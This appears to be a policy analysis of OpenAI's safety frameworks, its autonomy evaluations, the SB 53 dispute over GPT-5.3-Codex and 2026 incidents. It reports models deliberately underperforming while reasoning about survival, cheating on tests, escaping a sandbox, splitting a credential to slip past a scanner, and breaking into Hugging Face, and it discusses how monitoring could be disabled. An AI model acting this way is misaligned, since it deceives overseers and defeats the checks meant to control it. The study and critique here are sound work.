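OpenAI does not explain what counts as human direction. Every test begins with an instruction, so the sensible reading is that a person may set the goal but not steer the model towards it. It is less clear whether telling a stalled model to continue counts as steering.

### Replication and self-improvement

The 2023 framework put three capabilities under the heading of model autonomy. Version 2 separates them:

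| Capability | What the model must be able to do | Status in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a High-level harm through a long series of actions without human direction | Research Category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep running and grow, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Research Category |
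| AI self-improvement | Speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself | Tracked Category |

A model could have long-range autonomy without copying itself, since it could complete one attack and stop. Self-improvement doesn't require independence at the High level, because the threshold describes an assistant, which a researcher can direct all day. OpenAI treated self-improvement separately because it saw a distinct danger in AI progress accelerating rapidly and becoming hard to track, and because it measures that capability with different tests.

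OpenAI draws an odder line between autonomy and replication, counting replication only if the model does it without skills from the Tracked Categories. An agent that rents servers with money from fraud could qualify, but one that hacks into a data centre to house its copies would not, although the hacking might count towards long-range autonomy. This rule prevents OpenAI from counting the same danger twice. But an agent would presumably use whichever method worked, so evaluators who test the two capabilities separately could underestimate a model that combines them.

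### What a proxy for autonomy can show

OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It relied on proxies but named only one, TerminalBench, and gave neither the model's score nor the score that would have raised concern.

TerminalBench is a public set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as compiling a program or repairing a faulty configuration. Automated checks test whether the result works. A model needs these skills for almost any long attack on computer systems, so a very low score would be good evidence against long-range autonomy. A high score is much weaker evidence for it, because the tasks have clear goals and nobody is trying to stop the agent. The agent also does not have to deceive an employee or decide, days into an attack, whether its original plan is still worth following.

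Results on short tasks can also overstate how well a model will do on long ones, because errors accumulate. If an operation has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the operation, the chance of success is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, the model completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step operation about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step operation about once in 23,000 attempts.

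Now suppose a new model gets 99.9% of steps right. Its success on the ten-step task rises from 90% to 99%, which looks like a modest gain because the benchmark score was already near its maximum. Its success on the thousand-step operation rises from almost nothing to 37%. A proxy built from short tasks can therefore show little further progress just as long-range autonomy starts to appear.

Agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this formula underestimates how often a model that recovers well will succeed. Recovery is therefore one of the main things to measure, but short tasks give a model few chances to show it.

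A direct test would run a complete scenario from one of OpenAI's High threat models, with working defences and simulated employees for the model to deceive, and would last as long as a real attack. Testers would set the goal and then record every time they had to step in. This would be slow and expensive, which is presumably one reason OpenAI was still using proxies.

### The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex

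The best evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had some long-range autonomy comes from its cyber tests. It completed twelve of the fifteen Cyber Range scenarios, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that its steady progress through multi-step operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In the same document, OpenAI stated that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy needed for a serious internal incident. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve without reaching that level, but without a threshold nobody can say how far below it the model was.

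The model could also improvise. In one scenario, OpenAI expected it to listen to network traffic and find a flaw in a server's encryption. Instead, the model found that a logging service was sending out system records, decoded them and recovered the password. Another scenario used a vulnerability from 2025 that the model was supposed to look up online. The model had no web access in the test, but found the flaw by probing the service.

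The longest reported run of useful work is the tens of hours the model spent finding bugs for CAISI, the US government's testing body. According to OpenAI, the model was still making progress after at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), far more than fit in its context window, so it relied on compaction repeatedly. This persistence is impressive, but OpenAI does not describe how much CAISI's experts guided the model. Searching for bugs is also fairly forgiving, because an analyst who loses track can start again on another file, whereas an intruder who does so may already have set off an alarm.

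The evidence against long-range autonomy comes from tests that match OpenAI's definition more closely. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can coordinate a multi-stage operation, choose well between branches, respect constraints and recover when a system is not in the state it expected. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the benchmark's tasks. It also failed three Cyber Range scenarios, including one that required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic.

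When the model stopped before solving one of Irregular's other challenges, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. Irregular then resumed the session to make it continue. This behavior may be more revealing than the scores. It is about as close as the published evidence comes to a direct observation of the model working without direction, and it counts against autonomy. It is not very reassuring, though, because a simple script could restart the model just as well.

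GPT-5.3-Codex probably could not have run a High-level attack on a well-defended company from start to finish. There is less evidence about the danger it posed inside OpenAI, because no published test gave the model weeks of access to a realistic copy of OpenAI's systems.

### Sabotage and arguments from inability

Apollo Research's sabotage tests covered some of the skills an internal saboteur would need. Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to compromise another model by training it further, for example by inserting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or by making it underperform on tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Its score is an average of its best result in ten attempts at each task, whereas a real saboteur might get only one attempt before somebody noticed.

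Because the tasks were short and Apollo had ordered the sabotage, the score provides almost no evidence about whether the model could pursue a plan for weeks. Apollo's warning about safety arguments that rely mainly on inability is still sound. Such an argument works only if the model lacks at least one ability that the harm requires. If the model has the technical skill, the argument must rely on the model being bad at persisting or at concealing its actions, and OpenAI had no robust test of persistence over long periods.

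These arguments also depend on the model having tried to pass the tests it failed. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo observed this on question-and-answer tasks, so there is no particular reason to think it explains the result on CyScenarioBench, but a developer that uses a model's failures as evidence of inability has to check for it.

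### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task a model can manage. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *β* is 1, it is a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

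In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks long enough for it to fail often. When a test has few of these, one or two results can move the estimate by many hours.

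METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not get a figure it considered robust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI suggested that training the model to be more persistent may have contributed. If so, Sol's persistence, which long-range autonomy requires, also made the model harder to measure.

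A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work alone. A model might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in forty minutes. METR's tasks also leave out most of what OpenAI's definition adds, including the harmful goal and the people the model may need to deceive.

The danger implied by a given success rate also depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal with a hundred targets can tolerate failure against most of them, so a 50% horizon may understate the threat. A model trying to sabotage its developer may get caught the first time it fails, so even an 80% horizon may overstate what it can do undetected. The time horizon does have the advantage of being a number, and a developer could use it as an early warning that slower, more realistic tests are due.

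### From GPT-5.4 to Astra

OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its next two models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, as it had about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) again reported no evidence of the long-range autonomy a model would need to escape or sabotage research. This time OpenAI cited both TerminalBench and its monitoring of the internal use of similar models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, which had shown limited coherence and a limited ability to sustain a goal. It relied on the same two kinds of evidence for GPT-5.5. It also found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned in most categories, but saw no sign of severe misalignment.

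Observing real work is better than using a benchmark because the tasks can be longer and messier. But employees tend to give a model work they expect it to finish, and they step in when it goes wrong. Their experience is therefore better evidence of how well the model does its job than of how far it could get with a goal of its own. OpenAI did not state in either case how much coherence would have changed its conclusion.

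The system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, has no section on long-range autonomy and lacks the section on misalignment and internal deployment where OpenAI had made its earlier statements. It does include updates on two other Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and a study of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in OpenAI's internal coding work.

The omission came just as the old evidence against autonomy was running out. Sol solved seven of eleven CyScenarioBench challenges, five months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. In a UK AI Security Institute test that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If the steps were equally hard and independent, reliability per step would have risen from about 95% to 99%. Ten attempts are too few for an exact estimate, but they show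 how a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long operation.

Sol probably fell short of OpenAI's definition too, but for narrower reasons than GPT-5.3-Codex. The Institute tested Sol on a network smaller and simpler than a real company's, and judged it capable of attacking small networks with weak security once it had access and instructions. Irregular found that it was still weak in orchestration and operational security. In OpenAI's tests, Sol researched software vulnerabilities for several days, but with supervision and redirection. It did not produce a complete working attack on the hardened software, largely because it judged poorly which leads deserved more effort.

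By then, another OpenAI model had been even more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In limited use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. During one test, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

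Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that the most useful evaluations reflect the length of real deployments, which short terminal tasks cannot do. The company had acknowledged the lack of robust tests in February, and that lack now had practical consequences.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. This ability covers much of what long-range autonomy requires, but a model that can write exploits may still be unable to complete an attack or deceive the people in its way.

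OpenAI based the rating on its cyber threshold, so a threshold for autonomy is still missing. This may matter little for Astra, because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. But for a model that is only High in cyber, OpenAI's reading of the clause makes the misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy.

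## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws that make frameworks binding

In January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 began to require large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, a developer that broke its own framework risked little more than criticism. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after the law took effect, and a watchdog group soon accused the company of breaking the law by leaving out misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could owe the state a fine, depending on how one phrase in its framework is interpreted.

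### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

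SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer must also explain how it reviews safeguards before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. OpenAI's cyber row covers much the same risk. But SB 53 lets each developer decide what to commit to on these subjects, so a company could promise very little about internal use and still comply.

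SB 53 also has a condition that combines two requirements. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar intrusion in which a criminal directs the model through every step would seem to fall outside this part of the definition. The definition also covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, with no requirement that the model hack anything or act independently.

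The law lets developers change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework, which it can do in a system card. It must send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

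A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. No developer of a frontier model, large or small, may make such a statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework can still be liable for failing to comply with it.

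Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation of SB 53. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company classed as a large developer. The law doesn't specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one for each model or each day. For a company of OpenAI's size, a finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt more than the fine.

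### Which document OpenAI had to follow

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice. But OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

The document with that legal status in February was probably the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI's accusers treated it as binding, and in its reported reply the company disputed their reading of the text but did not object that they had the wrong document. This is fairly good evidence, but not proof. If OpenAI's SB 53 framework was a different document at the time, the accusation of non-compliance would have to rest on that document. The ban on misleading statements would still have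 applied to what OpenAI said in the Preparedness Framework about managing catastrophic risk.

OpenAI describes the new framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, which may go further. The two overlap but differ on several points that matter for the disputed clause:

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
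|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Cyber tier below the top one | High | Tier 2, worded much like High but referring to help for "small organizations" |
| Autonomy | A Research Category with no threshold | Part of the "loss of control" tiers, which are mostly exploratory |
| Misalignment safeguards | Required for large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model, on disputed conditions | No specific trigger |
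| Changes | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leaders decide | The legal department oversees updates, and OpenAI publishes material ones with reasons within 30 days |

The newer document does not contain the "in conjunction with" clause, but its middle tier for loss of control does combine two abilities. The model must have roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and be able to evade detection reliably, even when monitors read its chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't attach a particular safeguard to that tier, but promises to tailor its protections "as appropriate" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

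The disputed requirement may therefore no longer be part of the document that SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which could be an argument that the law covers the whole Preparedness Framework. The argument is not very strong, because the newer document specifically relies on only the appendix about who makes decisions for further detail. A company can comply with SB 53 while keeping its firmest promises in a document that the law does not make binding.

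### The accusation and the replies

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release on 5 February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation on 10 February. The group argued that the model had triggered the High cyber tier, that this tier required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

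The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

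OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company relied on the two-part reading in its system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the explanation. He wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. After reading the documents, he added, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

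### How well the two cases hold up

Calvin goes too far in denying any ambiguity. AI Lab Watch, which had no interest in defending OpenAI, called the same requirement "not clear" in April 2025, ten months before the launch. OpenAI therefore did not invent the ambiguity to excuse itself. But its claim to have "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous is weaker, because an outside critic had noticed the problem almost as soon as OpenAI published the text.

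The Midas Project's argument about benchmarks is weaker than its argument about the text. Leading a benchmark shows that a model is better than its rivals, but all of them might still be far from able to carry out an attack on the scale OpenAI's definition describes. The two-part reading also doesn't require OpenAI to prove "definitively" that a model lacks autonomy. The group has a stronger objection that OpenAI had not ruled out autonomy, which was the standard the company had used for the cyber rating.

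OpenAI's defence depends heavily on the wording that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. Nolan paraphrased the company as believing that the model lacked autonomy, which is a stronger claim. A model can demonstrate long-range autonomy only in a test that can reveal it, and OpenAI had no robust test of that kind.

The Safety Advisory Group's agreement is more useful to OpenAI, because the framework relies on expert judgment where tests fall short. The model's poor results on realistic cyber operations also gave the group some grounds for its view. But OpenAI published none of its reasoning about autonomy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members thought GPT-5.3-Codex was far below the necessary level or had simply seen nothing that worried them.

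OpenAI reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only when a model combines a High cyber rating with autonomy. If that reading is correct, the company has a reasonable defence, though the evidence on autonomy is limited. Its position is much harder to defend if a High cyber rating triggers the safeguards by itself, and some of the best evidence against it is in its own system card.

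### What OpenAI's internal monitoring could do

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had spent five months monitoring the models its employees used. The monitoring grew out of an effort to find signs of deception in models' chains of thought before the launch of GPT-5. By February 2026, it covered all internal use of Codex through standard scaffolds. It presumably did not cover employees who ran the model through their own software. Researchers who build their own tools may be among those most likely to give an agent unusual access.

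Reviewing a model's actions afterwards can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour and might catch a plan that takes weeks, but it cannot stop a model that needs two minutes to copy a password or switch off a log. If the model disables the monitor, there may be no record to review.

OpenAI accepted that this was not good enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the requirement is unconditional, the admission is serious, because OpenAI would have needed misalignment safeguards that met the framework's High standard before it deployed the model widely inside the company. The admission still doesn't prove a violation, because the framework lets OpenAI make its case in other ways. OpenAI might have used the monitoring results to support a claim about alignment, or Codex's default sandbox, which blocks network access and limits where the model can edit files, to support a claim about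 system architecture. However, users can relax both sandbox restrictions, so OpenAI would have had to show that its own employees did not do so in ways that undermined the claim.

OpenAI did not say it had assembled such a case. It described its work on monitoring, misalignment tests and measures of autonomy as a way to improve its "internal deployment posture" before more capable models arrived. This fits its view that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need a misalignment report. But it also suggests that if the unconditional reading is right, OpenAI probably lacked the report it needed.

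OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing all this, since a company trying to hide a violation would have had good reason to leave out the sentence about its monitoring. OpenAI's openness is relevant to whether it misled anyone, and perhaps to the size of a penalty, but SB 53 does not excuse a developer for falling short of its framework, even if the developer is open about it.

### Whether a note can change a framework

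OpenAI presented its note about the wording as a clarification. If the framework had always meant this, the note changed nothing and SB 53's rules for modifications did not apply. A court could still treat the note as evidence of what OpenAI intended, though its timing would be a reason for caution.

If the framework had previously required safeguards for every High cyber model, the note removed that requirement for models without long-range autonomy. SB 53 does not define a "material" modification, but dropping a safeguard for a class of dangerous models seems to be one. OpenAI would then have had until 7 March to publish the modified framework and its justification. The system card partly justifies the change by explaining why an attempt to escape or sabotage research would require autonomy. But the note looks inadequate as an amendment, because the card does not contain a modified framework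 and in September OpenAI was still linking to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

Timing is also a problem, because the disputed safeguards apply when OpenAI deploys a model widely inside the company, which can happen well before a public launch. OpenAI listed GPT-5.3-Codex among the models it was already monitoring internally. If it had concluded by late January that it could not rule out a High cyber rating, and employees were then using the model on a large scale, the duty would have arisen before the note appeared on 5 February, and a change published that day could not easily excuse an earlier failure to comply.

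OpenAI could easily have avoided most of this dispute by amending the clause before it deployed the model, explaining why, and then following the new text. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. Critics might have objected that OpenAI was weakening its safeguards, but they would have had little basis for accusing it of breaking its framework.

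The law would have allowed the same launch if OpenAI had amended its framework, but a company that amends its framework to remove a safeguard has to acknowledge the removal and give a reason that others can examine. It avoids that scrutiny if it can describe the same change as a clarification, so the 30-day rule protects the public only when companies acknowledge that they have changed their frameworks.

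### Reading unclear words against their author

Under a contract law rule called *contra proferentem*, when a clause can reasonably mean two things and nothing else settles the matter, courts prefer the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote it. Suppose an insurance policy excludes "flood damage" and a pipe bursts in the customer's kitchen. If the policy leaves real doubt about whether a burst pipe is a flood, the customer should win, because the insurer could have chosen clearer words.

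The same reasoning would count against OpenAI, because it wrote the clause alone and the people the safeguards are meant to protect had no say in it. If a developer can leave a requirement vague until a launch and then choose the convenient meaning, it has little reason to fix the wording earlier. Reading the clause against OpenAI would give every developer a reason to look for unclear wording before a launch.

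It is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule here, because a safety framework is not a contract. OpenAI did not negotiate it with California or receive anything in return for it. SB 53 makes compliance mandatory but has no provision on how to interpret an unclear framework. The legislature instructed courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. That instruction applies to the statute and not to documents written by companies, although a judge might think that reading frameworks leniently would defeat the statute's purpose.

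Even for contracts, California's Civil Code reserves the rule for uncertainty that remains after a court has tried the other rules of interpretation. A judge would first examine the wording of the cyber row, the rest of the framework and the reason for the safeguards. Those might be enough for the judge to find, for example, a duty to write a misalignment report for every High cyber model.

Courts are also reluctant to punish people under rules that do not give fair warning, and SB 53 is enforced through penalties. This principle favours OpenAI, but less than it would favour someone accused of breaking a vague law, because OpenAI wrote the clause itself. Although OpenAI can argue that it honestly understood the clause differently, it would struggle to argue that it had no chance to find out what the clause meant.

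The law on misleading statements may be a better fit than contract law. Under consumer protection law, a claim that reasonable people could read in two ways can be deceptive if either reading is false. A reader of OpenAI's table might reasonably have believed that every High cyber model would have misalignment safeguards before employees used it widely. Under SB 53, however, OpenAI could answer that it had described its framework in good faith and that its own reading was reasonable. The system card would support that argument because it disclosed both the ambiguity and the limits of the monitoring.

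A strict rule against drafters could also encourage companies to promise less. If the law enforces only what companies promise, they can reduce their legal risk by writing clearer promises or by making fewer of them. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, would be much harder to violate than the Preparedness Framework because it has exploratory tiers and leaves most of its safeguards to OpenAI's judgment, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing it this way.

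### The state's later case against OpenAI

Critics raised the clause again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's public actions have focused on the attack. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

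Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint makes a related accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure testing environments and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its opening summary bases this mainly on the July attack and similar incidents, in which models escaped from tests. A ruling for the state on those facts would not necessarily settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed a misalignment report in February.

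The available remedies may explain the choice of laws. SB 53 gives the Attorney General a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so a suit under the older statutes does not imply that OpenAI complied with SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told the AP that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

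The investigation also shows how hard it can be to check a company's compliance from outside. The Midas Project had to rely on what OpenAI published. The Attorney General could demand documents, but according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reported the office's claim that the company had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively. If the state has trouble finding out how many incidents took place, it may also have trouble finding out how the Safety Advisory Group judged a model's autonomy.

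### Europe, New York and Illinois

Developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, including at least one that the model in question has not reached. SB 53 says only that a framework's thresholds "may include" several tiers. The Code therefore makes it harder than SB 53 does for a developer to leave a capability such as autonomy without any threshold.

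A framework can define a tier without making clear which safeguards it triggers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control, as the Code requires, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory and doesn't link them to particular protections. The Code is more useful when a company finds that it hasn't followed its own framework, because OpenAI has committed, for the purposes of the Code, to draft and carry out a plan to correct any such failure.

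New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it gives them less time to report serious incidents and sets higher penalties for repeated violations. It creates a state office to oversee developers, and the office could ask what an unclear clause means before a launch depends on the answer. Neither state's law requires a particular rule about misalignment, so a clause like OpenAI's could cause the same dispute in New York.

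Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which could help with unclear conditions because an auditor must decide what a framework requires before reporting whether the company followed it. An auditor who examined the cyber row of OpenAI's framework in 2025 would have had to ask whether a High rating alone was enough to trigger the safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it had a model waiting for release. The benefit depends on the auditor's independence, because one who simply accepted the developer's explanation would have approved the two-part reading without asking for evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

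## The Critical tier and the 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In February 2026, the question was whether OpenAI had to apply any misalignment safeguards when using a High model internally. The need for safeguards is much harder to dispute for a Critical model, because the Preparedness Framework requires them during development, regardless of release plans, and sets no condition about autonomy. OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August, a few weeks after two of its models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems.

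### What a Critical rating requires

Critical capabilities open new routes to severe harm, with no past cases to learn from, so OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards before the harm has happened. Its description of Critical cyber risk includes attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model could attack that infrastructure long before being released, so safeguards added at release would be too late.

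For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A High model has to meet that test only at release. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. All three Tracked Categories include this requirement. In April 2025 OpenAI had a High standard but no Critical one, so it was promising to write the standard later and to stop development if a model reached Critical first.

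The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" what a Critical standard requires, which it could in principle do very quickly. Only the general duty to minimize risk requires it to build the protections as well. "Further development" could mean more training of the model in question, work on its successors, or everything employees do with it. The last reading would stop the tests and safety research OpenAI needs to write the standard, so a narrower one seems sensible.

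The table also leaves unclear whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough to trigger the halt. OpenAI treats a model as High when it cannot rule out that the model is High. It would be odd to require stronger evidence for Critical, where a mistake could do more harm.

### Two disclosures in one week

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of the unreleased model that had spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed such behaviour, and staff caught it by monitoring a small deployment. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught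 considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It had restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure.

OpenAI paused the model because of what the model had done, and did not attribute the pause to any tier. Its account gives no cyber rating for the model. Since few people had access, the rule on "large-scale internal deployment" might not have applied even if the model was High in cyber and highly autonomous. OpenAI acted sensibly without a trigger, but only after the event. By the time it took down results that the model had posted on a public site, other people had started using the method.

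OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident the next day. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without their usual guardrails, had cheated on a test of cyber skills. They did so by escaping from an isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

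Neither incident involved a publicly available version of a model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed on a test flight and hit people who were not even passengers. OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for a High model only when outsiders get access, so those safeguards could not have protected Hugging Face from a model still in testing. Hugging Face's protection depended on OpenAI's security controls and any safeguards OpenAI had against misaligned models.

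### Whether the models had already reached Critical

For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) interviewed several experts who thought OpenAI might already have crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that "a plain reading" would put the models over the threshold, since they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways in and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode also thought the model seemed to meet the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

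Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree. The threshold refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and he thought it might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. It also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, which a break-in at one company does not establish.

These objections concern only one of the two ways to reach Critical. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a broad goal, and this route has no requirement about severity or the number of systems. OpenAI's description of the risk lists operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations, and the models had used a zero-day. The main uncertainty is whether the targets were "hardened", a term the table does not define, though OpenAI had at least built its test environment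 to contain capable models. The experts' reading is therefore stronger than Johnston's caveat suggests, but OpenAI could still argue that one success did not show a general ability.

OpenAI's spokesperson did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in, was the first model it had designated Critical. Together, the announcements imply that neither model involved in the attack had received that rating, but they do not explain why.

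The missing explanation matters more because OpenAI's practice is precautionary. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had asked only whether it could rule out the higher tier. Test results from an artificial network leave some doubt about whether a model could break into a real company, and the July attack removed that doubt. OpenAI may still have had good reasons to rule out Critical for both models, but those reasons would have had to depend on the threshold's more specific conditions, such as how well defended the targets were.

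### The renewed charge about misalignment safeguards

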